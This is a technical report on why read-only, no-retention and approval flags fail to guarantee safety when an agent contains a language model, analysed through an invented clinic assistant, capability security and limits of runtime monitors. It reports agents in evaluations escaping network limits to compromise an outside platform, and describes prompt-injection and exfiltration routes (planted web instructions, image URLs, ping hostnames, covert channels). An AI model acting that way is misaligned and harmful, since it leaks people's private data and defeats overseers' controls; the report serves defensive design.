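# Read-Only, No-Retention and Scope Flags That Hold Only if a Language Model Behaves

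## What a runtime flag is and why safety arguments use it

A runtime flag is a value that software can read while a system is running and treat as true or false. Common examples are "read-only" and "no retention", which means that a supplier keeps no copy of the data it processes. Programs check flags before starting an operation, and stop or ask a person if the value is false. People rely on flags too, and usually infer more than the value itself states. A manager who learns that a database connection is read-only will tend to conclude that the software using it can't harm the people whose data is in the database. Here, *flag* means the value, and *guarantee* means the claim about real-world effects that people take a true flag to establish.

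The difference between a flag and its guarantee matters more when the software contains a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Engineers can read ordinary code to work out what it will do with a patient's record, but they cannot do this for a model, whose output depends on everything it has just read. A condition is *model-dependent* if, even when its flag is true, its guarantee holds only when the model behaves in a certain way.

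### Agents, tools and tool servers

A language model on its own produces text and changes nothing outside the conversation. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how the user must carry out the steps the model suggests, by opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the e-mail. A *language-model agent* can take these steps itself. It combines a model with software that carries out some of the model's output as actions, feeds the results back, and lets the model continue until the task is finished. *Agentao* (2026), which describes one such piece of software, distinguishes an agent from a chatbot by its side effects, since an agent can modify files, run commands and call outside services.

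The model acts through *tools*, which are functions that the software offers it, and a *tool call* is a request to run one of them with particular inputs. Many agents obtain their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. A supplier runs a *tool server*, and the application that contains the model connects to it as a client. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client requests the list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an input format. The model reads these and picks a tool. In the specification's example, the client then calls `get_weather` with the input "New York", the server returns a line of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies, and the client passes that line to the model.

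The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own reading of the situation, although it recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. It also allows a server's list of tools to change, so an inspection from last month may not describe the system running today.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is now widely used. The release note for its July version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits, though this probably includes many automated installations. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 publicly listed tools, which found that tools that directly modify outside systems rose from 27% to 65% of usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

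MCP tools can carry flags of their own. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's March post on tool annotations lists four optional true-or-false hints: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a client can safely repeat a call, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. In the post's example, a client might skip the confirmation dialog when the read-only hint is true. A single value from a supplier can thus determine whether a person sees an action before it happens. A tool without hints counts by default as one that may modify and destroy things. The specification requires clients to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server.

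Products differ in how much weight they give the read-only hint. According to *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*, part of the documentation for the code editor VS Code, the hint affects default confirmation in an older mode that the editor will drop in February 2027. For the newer mode, the documentation warns developers not to assume that the hint bypasses approval. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools on reachable servers in the official MCP registry and found that hints were widely used but too coarse to fully express any of the properties the researchers needed for reliable workflows, such as a guarantee that a repeated payment request does not pay twice.

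### Prompt injection

Agents read much text that their operators did not write, including e-mails, web pages and tool results. *Prompt injection* is text placed in the data a model reads, which the model then follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

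Databases faced an attack similar to prompt injection for years, and programmers learned to stop it because a database engine can keep commands separate from stored data. A language model predicts the next piece of a single stretch of text, with no built-in boundary between what the operator asked for and what a stranger wrote. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way the database attack was. Designers should therefore plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. Training and filtering can lower the rate of successful attacks, but they can't support a safety argument that requires the rate to be zero.

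### Safety cases and conditional certificates

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, takes this definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes a growing body of work on applying the methods of safety-critical industries to the most capable AI systems. AISI lists three parts of a safety case, which are a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument linking the two. A flag supports the claim through that argument. If the evidence is "the database is read-only" and the claim is "patients come to no harm", the argument has to explain how the first supports the second.

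A *conditional safety certificate* is a safety claim that experts approve in advance and that applies only while stated conditions are true at runtime. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2015), in *WAP*, explain the need for one with a tractor and the baler it pulls to gather cut crops into bales. The baler can take over the tractor's speed and steering, but the baler's manufacturer does not know how safe those functions are on every tractor a farmer might own. Tractors, balers, sensors and displays from different firms combine in too many ways for anyone to analyse each combination beforehand, and combining safe parts does not guarantee a safe whole. Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015), in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, make the general point that traditional safety methods rely on a complete understanding of the system and its surroundings, which nobody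 has when the parts are first connected in the field. The remedy is to finish part of the checking during operation. The manufacturer certifies what the baler will guarantee if certain demands hold, and the machines check those demands once they are coupled, by rules that a later section describes. Some of the conditions are *runtime evidence*, facts that the system checks during operation, and Schneider and colleagues accept as such evidence "any runtime analysis providing a Boolean result", meaning true or false.

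Agents have the same supply problem as tractors. *Agentao* lists local programs, plugins, protocol servers and other agents as possible origins of a tool, each with its own provenance and side effects. Flags are attractive as runtime evidence because a safety engineer cannot examine every combination, and a flag is quick to read, easy to log and already in the right form for a certificate. These advantages also make it easy to forget that whoever writes the certificate must show why the guarantee follows when the condition is true.

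### An invented example: the clinic assistant

In this invented example, a group of clinics runs an appointments assistant that answers patients' messages and helps rearrange their visits. It has five parts: a language model hosted by an outside provider, a patient database, an e-mail tool, a web-fetch tool that retrieves public pages, and an outside translation service. The database connection is read-only. To move an appointment, the assistant submits a proposal, and a separate booking program makes the change after a receptionist approves it. E-mails go out without approval because sending one doesn't change any appointment or record.

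Before each session a start-up program reads four flags and opens the session only if all four are true.

| Flag | What the software checks | Guarantee that people read into it |
|---|---|---|
| Database read-only | The assistant's database account has no right to write | The assistant can look at records but can do no harm with them |
| No retention by the model provider | The no-retention setting is on for the clinic group's account | No copy of a patient's data remains outside the clinic group |
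| Scope limited to one clinic | The database returns records of one clinic only | The assistant's work affects that clinic's patients and nobody else |
| Human approval before any change | The booking program rejects changes that lack a receptionist's approval | A person has understood and agreed to every change |

The middle column lists facts about settings and programs, which an engineer can confirm in an afternoon. The entries in the right column are about patients, and they cover much more than the setting in the same row.

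### Three ways for a guarantee to fail

The simplest failure is a flag that misreports the configuration. Suppose the start-up program reads the settings of the clinic's test database, where the account is read-only, while the live connection uses an account that can write. The flag then marks the connection as read-only when it is not. Suppliers' statements are a likely source of such errors. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 19,200 tool descriptions from 2,214 MCP servers with the code behind them and finds a mismatch in 9.93%. Its illustration is a weather tool described as a plain query that also stores the city, updates a profile of the user and reports the query to an analytics service. The figure comes from an automated checker that uses a language model, and it covers descriptions in ordinary language rather than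 true-or-false hints. It is therefore a rough guide to how often suppliers' statements depart from their code, not a measure of the share of false flags.

A flag can also report the configuration correctly while the code that enforces it has a defect. The clinic's database might apply the one-clinic rule to ordinary searches but not to records that staff imported from an older system. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes an automated scan of 10,121 MCP servers that produced 27,123 reports of possible weaknesses. The researchers checked a sample of 150 by hand and confirmed 124 of them in an isolated test environment. Some of the confirmed weaknesses appear only when an agent uses several tools in sequence. For example, browsing, clicking and uploading can together disclose a file. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) observes that safety work has concentrated on the model,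 third-party content and the agent's outward behaviour, and has assumed that the software between the model and its tools is correct.

Both failures are serious, and both have a familiar fix, which is to correct the value or repair the code. Neither fix helps with the remaining failure, in which the flag is accurate and the enforcement works as designed, but the guarantee still fails because it needed the model to behave. This failure makes a condition model-dependent, and the rest of this report is about it.

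For example, a patient of the clinic asks how to prepare for a scan on Thursday. The assistant reads her record to find out which scan she is having. This is lawful and is what the connection is for. It then fetches a public web page with advice on preparing for scans. Someone has planted an instruction on that page to send the patient's record to a certain address "for verification". The model follows the instruction and calls the e-mail tool with that address and the text of the record, and the tool sends the message, as it was designed to.

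All four flags were true before the e-mail was sent, and they are still true. The database received one read request and no write requests. The model provider deleted the text after answering. The record belonged to the right clinic, and the booking program had no proposed change to hold for approval. But a copy of the record is now in a stranger's mailbox. The patient was harmed through a read-only connection, and her data is still stored outside the clinic group despite the no-retention setting.

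The same failure can happen without an attacker planting a sentence. If an employer writes to confirm that the patient has an appointment on Thursday, the model might mention what the scan is for as a helpful detail, and the flags would still be true.

The MCP project's post on annotations discusses this familiar security problem, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. Researchers have demonstrated such an attack with a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. The clinic's assistant has all three elements of the trifecta, each from a different supplier, and the post concludes that the risk belongs to the session as a whole. A flag on the database can't reveal that risk, because the database is the same whether or not the session also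 includes an e-mail tool.

The clinic forgot to control its outgoing e-mail and should add a rule, as a sceptic who sees nothing here peculiar to language models would advise. Such rules are the best remedy where they are feasible. But without one, the safety case depended on the model's good judgement about what to put in an e-mail, and nobody wrote this premise down or gathered evidence for it.

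Strong evidence that the model will always work as intended would have been hard to get. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, find no way to obtain such evidence for learned components. They write about vehicles and machinery, where these components mostly interpret camera images, and advise engineers to assign responsibility for safety to other parts of the system. A model-dependent condition returns that responsibility to the learned component, while the certificate appears to rest on a database setting.

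## Working out whether a guarantee depends on the model

Decades ago, computer security researchers distinguished what a program may do directly from everything its actions could lead to. This distinction can be used to find the assumption about the model that a safety case has left out.

### Permission and authority

In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro define a program's *permission* as what it may do to an object it can access directly. Its *authority* includes every effect it can cause, directly or through other programs. In their example, a program called Alice may read `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists the accounts on a Unix computer. Another program, Bob, may not, but Alice can send Bob messages and uses them to send copies of the text. Bob now has authority to read the file, although Bob's permissions haven't changed and Alice has broken no rule.

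The current settings show what Bob has permission to do, but his authority also depends on how Alice behaves. The clinic's read-only flag describes a permission, whereas "can do no harm" is a claim about authority. In the clinic, the model is in Alice's position, and the stranger who received the patient's record by e-mail is in Bob's. A list of accounts with access to the database would not include the stranger. Miller and Shapiro make the same criticism of Karger and Herbert's proposal to give security officers a list of everyone with permission to access a compromised object.

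Nobody can predict in general what Bob will end up with, so Miller and Shapiro calculate limits on it. An *arrangement-only* limit depends on which programs may reach which others, not on how they behave. If no chain of permissions leads from the file to Bob, he cannot get it, even if every program involved is hostile. If there is a chain, he might. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, describe the check as observing that one part of a graph has no connection to the rest.

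A *partially behavioural* limit adds knowledge of how some of the programs behave, which can rule out outcomes that would otherwise seem possible. Suppose Alice is a ten-line program that counts the lines in the file and sends Bob the total. An engineer can read the code and conclude that Bob will learn only that number. This conclusion is tighter than one based on the arrangement alone, but it depends on how well the engineer understands Alice. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and their limits.

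### The confused deputy

A program can have more authority than the person using it, and an outsider can exploit the difference. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case involving a compiler at Tymshare, a computer-sharing firm. Engineers wanted the compiler to record which language features people used, so they gave it permission to write files in its own directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the firm's billing file, which was in that directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the firm lost its billing information.

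Hardy points out that the debugging code was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong when somebody added the licence. The compiler had authority from both its user and its licence, and could not specify which it was using. His remedy is a *capability*, a reference that both identifies an object and carries the right to use it. Users then supply a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user with no right to the billing file cannot supply one for it.

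The clinic's assistant is a deputy of the same kind, because it uses the clinic's right to read records while taking requests from anyone who writes to it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable", unlike classical deputies, which engineers can repair. The reason, according to *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026), is that the classical remedies assume a deputy that can reliably tell instructions from data. Capabilities still help when ordinary software decides which ones the model receives, since the model cannot misuse one it doesn't hold. But a model that holds both a patient's record and an e-mail tool can send the record to the wrong person.

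### The confinement problem

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a program someone else wrote. The customer wants the results, but also wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson requires that even a misbehaving program be unable to leak. He notes that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, usually leaves the customer no evidence.

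Lampson starts with the obvious ways a program can leak data. It can remember the data until its owner next calls it, write a file that the owner can read, or send a message. It can also encode the data in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. Restricting the form of the bill only reduces this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". A program can even signal by varying how heavily it loads the computer. Lampson calls routes like this *covert channels* because nobody intended them to carry information.

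A program that is not allowed to call any other program is safe, but Lampson considers such isolation impractical. He proposes instead that when a confined program calls one that the customer does not trust, the called program must be confined too. For an agent, someone must either have grounds to trust each tool with the patient's data or confine the tool along with the model. A safety case that covers only the database provides no grounds to trust the e-mail tool and does not show that the tool is confined.

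### The worst-case test

These ideas combine into a test that a reviewer can carry out on paper, before anyone measures how the model behaves.

1. Write the guarantee as a sentence about effects. It should say who must not learn something, or what must not change.
2. Draw every program, data store and person involved, with an arrow from each to whatever it can send to. Include stores that outlast the session.
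3. Replace the model with an opponent who chooses all its outputs. Leave everything else as it is.
4. Follow every path from the opponent to an effect that the sentence forbids. For each path, write down what the model would have to do, or refrain from doing, for the guarantee to hold.

The items from step 4 are the missing premises. If there are none, the guarantee does not depend on the model.

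Let S(m) be the whole system with m in the model's place, where m can be any rule for producing outputs. The flag describes the configuration, so it has the same value for every m. A guarantee is model-independent if it holds in S(m) for every m. It is model-dependent if it holds for the model the designers intended but fails for some other m, and false if it fails even for the intended model.

We can imagine the model as an opponent without believing it is malicious. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) assumes only that models are unreliable, and treats their output as an input to an authorisation decision rather than the decision itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes no assumption about the model's behaviour, so its requirements apply equally to manipulation, ordinary errors and misaligned objectives. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*,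 Mellafe Zuvic (2026) considers a request to redirect a payout, which could come from a model that read a malicious page or from one with a hidden backdoor. The same check has to stop both. Baig and colleagues assume an attacker fully controls the model when they ask whether an agent can read data its user is not entitled to see.

The opponent can only choose outputs, but those outputs are inputs to other software, which may have defects or unexpected uses. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, agents with restricted network access in OpenAI's internal evaluations in 2026 got requests out to the internet through a shared package registry, a service that supplies software libraries. They went on to compromise Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A diagram of direct network connections would not have shown this path, because the registry made the outside requests on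 the agents' behalf. Large general-purpose services therefore need more suspicion in step 2 than a short program that does one thing.

The analysis needs a separate assumption about how people behave. Miller and Shapiro treat a human user as another participant in the graph, able to pass things on like any program. The cautious assumption is that a person may do anything their permissions allow once the opponent's text reaches them. A milder assumption, such as that receptionists check every request against the record, may be reasonable, but it needs its own evidence.

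### The clinic assistant under the test

The guarantee that people read into the clinic's read-only flag is that the assistant "can look at records but can do no harm with them". As a sentence about effects this fails immediately, since an opponent could reply to a patient with advice to stop taking a medicine. The reviewer might try two narrower sentences:

- Text from a patient's record reaches only that patient, the clinic's staff and the model provider.
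- No record in the patient database changes because of anything the assistant does.

The list has to include the model provider because the model runs on the provider's computers, which receive every record the assistant reads. Without that entry, the sentence would be false in normal operation, even with a well-behaved model.

The model reads incoming messages, records from one clinic, web pages and translations. It sends replies, e-mails, web addresses, text for translation and proposals to move appointments. Suppose also that each proposal has a free-text note for the receptionist, whose own account can edit records. The opponent then has at least these paths:

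| Path | What the opponent could bring about | Premise about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the person writing | The person learns another patient's diagnosis | It reveals a record only to the patient concerned |
| Note to the receptionist, who can edit records | The receptionist deletes an allergy that the note calls a clerical error | It never gives staff a false reason to change a record |
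| E-mail tool | A stranger receives a record | It e-mails record text only to the patient concerned |
| Web-fetch tool | A site's owner receives record text inside the address of a requested page | It never puts record text into a web address |
| Translation service | An outside company receives a whole record | It never sends record text for translation |

Data can leave through the model's reply, a path that is easy to overlook because it involves no tool call. Mellafe Zuvic built a program that checks each tool call before it runs, and states that the program does not constrain text returned to the user. Some applications act on that text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac in which the app displayed an invisible image whose web address contained the user's data. When the app fetched the image, it sent the data to the attacker. The planted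 instruction had also entered the app's long-term memory, so later conversations leaked too. This is a modern form of Lampson's remembering program, and it is why the drawing includes lasting stores.

The receptionist's row shows that the guarantee about changes can fail even though the assistant's database account cannot write. The model has no permission to edit a record, but it has authority to get one edited because it can send text to the receptionist, who does have permission. The booking program's approval check doesn't prevent this, because the receptionist edits the record directly.

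The web-fetch tool only retrieves pages, and a supplier could honestly flag it as read-only. *CapLite* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents on small models, treats a web address as authority even in a read-only tool, because fetching an address chosen by an attacker is itself an effect. The coding agent Claude Code had a similar gap. It required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts how a prompt hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and put them in the name of the computer it pinged. Looking up that name sent the keys to the attacker.

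The translation row shows a different fault. If a patient who speaks little English asks about her scan, a helpful assistant will send details from her record to the translation company. The sentence about disclosure is then false even though the assistant hasn't misbehaved. The clinic must either add the company to the permitted recipients or stop using it for such messages.

Deleting an arrow removes its premise, so a clinic that drops the web-fetch tool no longer depends on what the model puts in web addresses. Narrowing an arrow may still leave a leak. If the tool can fetch only 1,024 approved pages from one site, the model's choice of page can still send the site's owner up to ten bits, enough to identify one of 1,024 diagnoses. Each request looks ordinary, and the leak appears only when someone compares runs on different records. Miller and Shapiro leave covert channels out of their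 analysis, so an arrow drawing alone cannot justify the claim that nothing leaks.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

One could object that every useful agent would fail the worst-case test. An appointments assistant, for example, is useless if it cannot reply to patients, and the reply is the first path in the table.

Miller and Shapiro have some sympathy for this objection. They complain that formal security researchers had spent thirty years reasoning only from the arrangement of permissions, and had "proved" impossible some policies that programmers were already using. One was revoking access after granting it. Alice can do this by giving Bob a small forwarding program, the Caretaker, instead of direct access to a third program, Carol. The Caretaker passes Bob's messages on to Carol until Alice tells a companion program to cut the link. The arrangement of permissions alone cannot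 rule out that the Caretaker will give Bob direct access to Carol, but its few lines of code show that it will not.

They call such cases "failures of conservatism", in which a system can enforce the policy but the analysis is too crude to show it. They solve this by applying the arrangement-only limit to possible adversaries and relying on behaviour only where someone understands it. The worst-case test follows this division, so step 3 replaces only the model. For example, the clinic could put a short program in front of the e-mail tool to restrict messages to the address in the current patient's file. If ordinary software selects the current patient, even the opponent cannot e-mail a stranger.

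Protection of this kind can make a system less able to complete tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns of CaMeL, a system in which a model writes a plan as a program and an interpreter checks each step against a policy. In one category of attack on one model, 138 of 141 attacks succeeded with the policy check off. With the check on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its ability to complete tasks collapsed. In the same comparison, another system, RANDORI, achieved near-perfect security without that loss, so the loss depends partly on the design.

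In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents under a strict rule that treats an agent as sensitive from the moment it receives sensitive data. In tasks of 20 tool calls, 4 of them sensitive at the outset, the share of calls labelled sensitive was about 5 percentage points higher when everything was routed through a central agent than with an ideal layout. Better layouts reduced the spread of the label but could not stop it. The simulation contained no language model, and a sensitive label means that a policy might block the call, not that the task failed.

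An agent's autonomy matters as well as its task completion. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) accepts that agents with fixed security rules complete fewer tasks than agents with probabilistic defences, but argues that the rules let an agent do more without asking a person. For a clinic, fewer interruptions might be worth some refused requests.

These drawbacks come from blocking paths, which the worst-case test does not require, since it only lists premises. A clinic may keep the reply path open and support its premise with measurements of how often the model reveals the wrong record. Its safety case is then weaker than one with no such premise, but the clinic is honest about what the case relies on.

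### Can a language model take the Caretaker's part?

Some designs use a second model to inspect the first model's e-mails, or instruct the assistant to protect patient data. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the designer relies on a component's behaviour to tighten a limit. Miller and Shapiro do this too, but with programs short enough for an engineer to work out what they will do with any input.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, doubt that a model can meet this standard, because training gives only a statistical guarantee. If a model correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can keep trying to find one in the remaining 1%. Testing cannot rule this out because, as Baig and colleagues put it, passing a number of trials "bounds a rate and not a possibility". Across 27 models that Mellafe Zuvic reports on, an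 average of 60% of attacks led cheaper models to attempt an unauthorised action, compared with 19% for flagship models. One flagship model scored zero, which is a good reason to prefer it, but a different attack could still work.

There are also mathematical reasons to doubt that a model can always tell trusted text from untrusted text. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) study models that process both through the same internal representations in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. The more the representations of the two kinds of text overlap, the less reliably any method can recover a text's origin from them. The paper measures this overlap with the total variation distance, d, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If both origins are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − d)/2, so a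 distance of 0.98 still leaves an error rate of at least 1%. An attacker can aim for the overlap, where mistakes are most likely. The result applies to models that do not enforce a separation between the two kinds of text, and it leaves open whether a different architecture could provide one.

Checking every possible free-text input is infeasible. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) allows 10^50 different ten-token messages. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier which only observes a model's answers must, in the worst case, query every possible input before it can certify a property. The paper suggests that verification may be feasible where the permitted inputs have a formal structure that a verifier can treat as a whole.

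*BEAVER* (2025), a verifier for models whose internal parameters are public, is the best evidence that some things can be proved about a large model's behaviour. Given a prompt and a property that software can check, it computes proven upper and lower bounds on the probability that the response has the property, rather than estimating that probability from a sample. But each pair of bounds applies to only one prompt, and the clinic would need bounds for every message a patient might send and every page a stranger might write.

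Another proposal is to have the model write a small program and rely on that instead. In *CapLite*, the model fixes its list of write actions before it reads any tool results, and other software ensures that nothing it reads later can add to the list or reorder it. That software enforces the limit whatever the model writes. Writing a program is not enough without such enforcement. In two of the CaMeL reruns without policy checks, the task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The model wrote a plan with a loop that could call whichever tool the file named, so an attacker who controlled the file could direct the agent.

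A model could serve as the Caretaker in a narrow job where engineers can check every input, such as choosing between two form letters based on a fixed set of coded requests. The clinic's correspondence is open-ended, so the diagram should show the model as the opponent there.

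## Which guarantees a runtime monitor can check

The worst-case test produces a list of premises about the model. Ordinary software can remove a premise by watching the agent and stopping it before it breaks the guarantee, as the address check on the clinic's e-mail tool would. But any program that watches one session at a time cannot enforce some guarantees, because the record of one session does not show whether they were kept.

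### What one run can show

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out the limit on what a runtime monitor can enforce. Schneider considers a monitor that follows the steps of one run of a program and ends the run if the next step would break the policy. Firewalls work this way, as do most access controls in operating systems. The monitor can base its decision on what the program has done so far, but not on what it will do later or what it would have done with different data.

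Such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions. First, the policy must apply to each run separately, so that a system complies if all its runs do. Second, if the beginning of a run is unacceptable, no later step may make it acceptable, because the program might stop before taking that step. Third, every run that breaks the policy must do so after finitely many steps, or the monitor would never reach a point where it should intervene. A policy that meets these conditions is a *safety property*, which means only that some specified bad event never happens. This is narrower than the meaning of "safety" in a safety case.

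Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send a message after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file yet. Defining "send" is harder, because the engineer has to find every way the program can send a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". A reviewer has a similar task in the worst-case test, which requires finding every arrow.

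A promise that every patient will eventually get a reply is not a safety property, since an unfinished run could always go on to include the reply. A monitor can't enforce some safety properties either, such as a guarantee that nobody waits more than sixty seconds, because time keeps passing after the monitor ends the run.

*Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that holds back an agent's effect while the agent keeps working, and decides later whether to release it. Because it can wait, this monitor can enforce strictly more policies than one that must decide at once, but it still can't observe what the agent would have done with different data.

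To check that secret data does not influence an output, a monitor must know what the model would have written if the data had been different. Suppose a clinic's assistant tells an employer that a patient will be back at work on Friday. If it would have written the same sentence whatever the diagnosis, the employer has learned nothing about her health. But if it writes "Friday" after a dental check and "Monday" after a biopsy, an employer who knows this pattern can infer that she had the dental check. The session log would contain the same message either way, so it would not show whether the diagnosis had influenced the output.

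Schneider observes that whether information flows from x to y in one run depends partly on the values y takes in other possible runs. The absence of such a flow is therefore not a property of single runs, so no monitor of this kind can enforce a policy that forbids exactly these flows. Such a monitor can enforce a stricter policy that rules them out, such as forbidding all e-mail after the assistant has read a record, but it then also blocks harmless messages.

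### Noninterference and hyperproperties

The standard definition of "does not influence" comes from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. In symbols, let w be a sequence of commands from various users, and let view(u, w) be what user u sees after it. Let w∖G be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with group G′ if, for every w and every u in G′,

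view(u, w) = view(u, w∖G).

If G is the doctors who enter diagnoses and u is the employer, the equation compares the real run with one in which nobody entered a diagnosis. The second run never happened, so a monitor has no record of it.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, supply a general vocabulary for such policies. A *trace* is the record of one run, and a system is the set T of all the traces it can produce. A *trace property* is a set P of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces are in P (T ⊆ P). A *hyperproperty* is a set H of acceptable systems, and a system satisfies it if T ∈ H, so whether a trace is acceptable can depend on which other traces the system can produce. They give the example of requiring an average response time of less than a second over all runs, which a single slow run neither satisfies nor breaks.

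A trace property is a *single-run property* because whether an execution complies depends only on that execution. Noninterference is a *relational property*, so checking it requires comparing executions.

Removing behaviour from a program can break a relational property, although it can never break a single-run property. For example, a program might output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with nothing to determine which. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If an engineer removes the first two options, the program always reveals the secret.

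One family of hyperproperties is free of this problem. In a *k-safety* hyperproperty, at most k finite traces are always enough to demonstrate a violation. For noninterference in a system that should look deterministic to outsiders, k is 2, and the condition is that for all t and t′ in T,

if t and t′ look the same to an outsider at the start, they look the same throughout.

Any pair of traces that breaks this rule is enough to prove a violation. Clarkson and Schneider show that checking a k-safety hyperproperty of one system amounts to checking an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. The usual methods for checking safety properties therefore still work, provided that someone supplies the extra runs.

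### The calendar example

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, October 2026) applies this theory to software that checks an agent's actions one by one. Its example is an assistant that must find a time for a team meeting. The user has authorised the assistant to share when she is free or busy, so the times it offers may depend on whether each slot is free, but not on why a slot is busy.

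Suppose slots 10 and 11 are both free. In one run, a busy slot elsewhere in the calendar is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another run, the same busy slot is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. In both runs, the assistant reads the calendar, finds the free slots and proposes one, and each step is permitted. But the choice of slot reveals something about why the busy slot is taken.

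The purpose condition rules this out. For each run t, let low(t) be the declared purpose and the other inputs that are not sensitive, hi(t) the sensitive context that the agent may read, and obs(t) what it discloses. The policy supplies two functions. D picks out the part of the context that disclosures may depend on, here the free or busy status of each slot. α picks out the parts of a disclosure that matter, here the slots offered, any reasons given, the level of detail and the recipient. A set of runs S satisfies the condition if, for all t and t′ in S,

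low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) together imply α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

If two runs match on everything the purpose allows to affect disclosure, they must disclose the same information. The calendar runs have the same purpose and free slots but disclose different slots, so the pair violates the condition.

A monitor that sees only one run and never raises a false alarm cannot detect violations of this condition. For any run t, there could be a system that produces only t. The condition compares pairs of runs, and the only pair in that system is t with itself, which discloses the same thing both times. The system therefore satisfies the condition, and the monitor must accept t. Since t could be any run, the monitor accepts every run and detects no violations. This is true however the monitor reaches its decisions, so using a more capable model as the monitor makes no difference.

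The monitor cannot determine whether the assistant chooses slots by the hidden reason. An assistant that always offers slot 10 leaks nothing, and its run looks exactly like the first of the two calendar runs. An alarm on that run counts as a false alarm here because the run is innocent by itself, even though the alarm would be correct if the assistant did choose slots by the hidden reason.

Pandey and colleagues prove that the purpose condition is relational exactly when the permitted information leaves the agent some choice about what to disclose, and they assume that useful assistants have such a choice. If the scheduling tool could only offer the earliest free slot, the reasons could not affect the offer, and there would be no violation to detect. Pandey and colleagues concede that choosing D and α for a real workflow can take substantial human judgement. Choosing them badly changes which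 disclosures count as violations, but doesn't make violations visible in a single run.

Whether a runtime monitor can check a guarantee depends partly on its wording. "The assistant never e-mails text from a record to an employer" is a single-run property if it refers to copied text, and a program can check each message for such text. "An employer learns nothing about a patient's diagnosis" is relational, meaning that it depends on how different runs compare. A reviewer can tell the two kinds apart by asking if a complete and accurate log of one session would be enough to show whether the guarantee held in that session.

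### Models that answer at random

The same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. An assistant that tosses a coin between slots 10 and 11 violates the condition as written, since two matching runs can disclose different slots, but its choice reveals nothing about the reasons. The requirement for such a model has to concern probabilities. Let Y be the disclosure α(obs), and H the sensitive context outside what the purpose covers. Then, for every disclosure y,

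P(Y = y | low, D(hi), H = h) must be the same for every h.

A single run still can't show whether the assistant leaks the reason a slot is busy. Suppose the monitor sees the assistant offer slot 10. The coin-tossing assistant does this half the time, whatever the reason. A leaky assistant might do it 90% of the time when the reason is an ordinary meeting and 10% of the time when it is an interview. Either assistant could have made the offer, so any fixed response by the monitor is wrong for one of them. Comparing many runs helps, but Pandey and colleagues show that no finite number gives certainty for every possible agent, because a leaky agent's behavior can be arbitrarily close to a harmless one's.

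Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates how many reruns that comparison needs. If the hidden data shifts the distribution of responses by a total variation distance of ε, a reliable test needs a number of reruns proportional to 1/ε² for each version of the hidden data. Detecting a shift of 10 percentage points in the probability of a "yes" answer to a yes-or-no question takes on the order of 100 reruns, and detecting a one-point shift takes on the order of 10,000.

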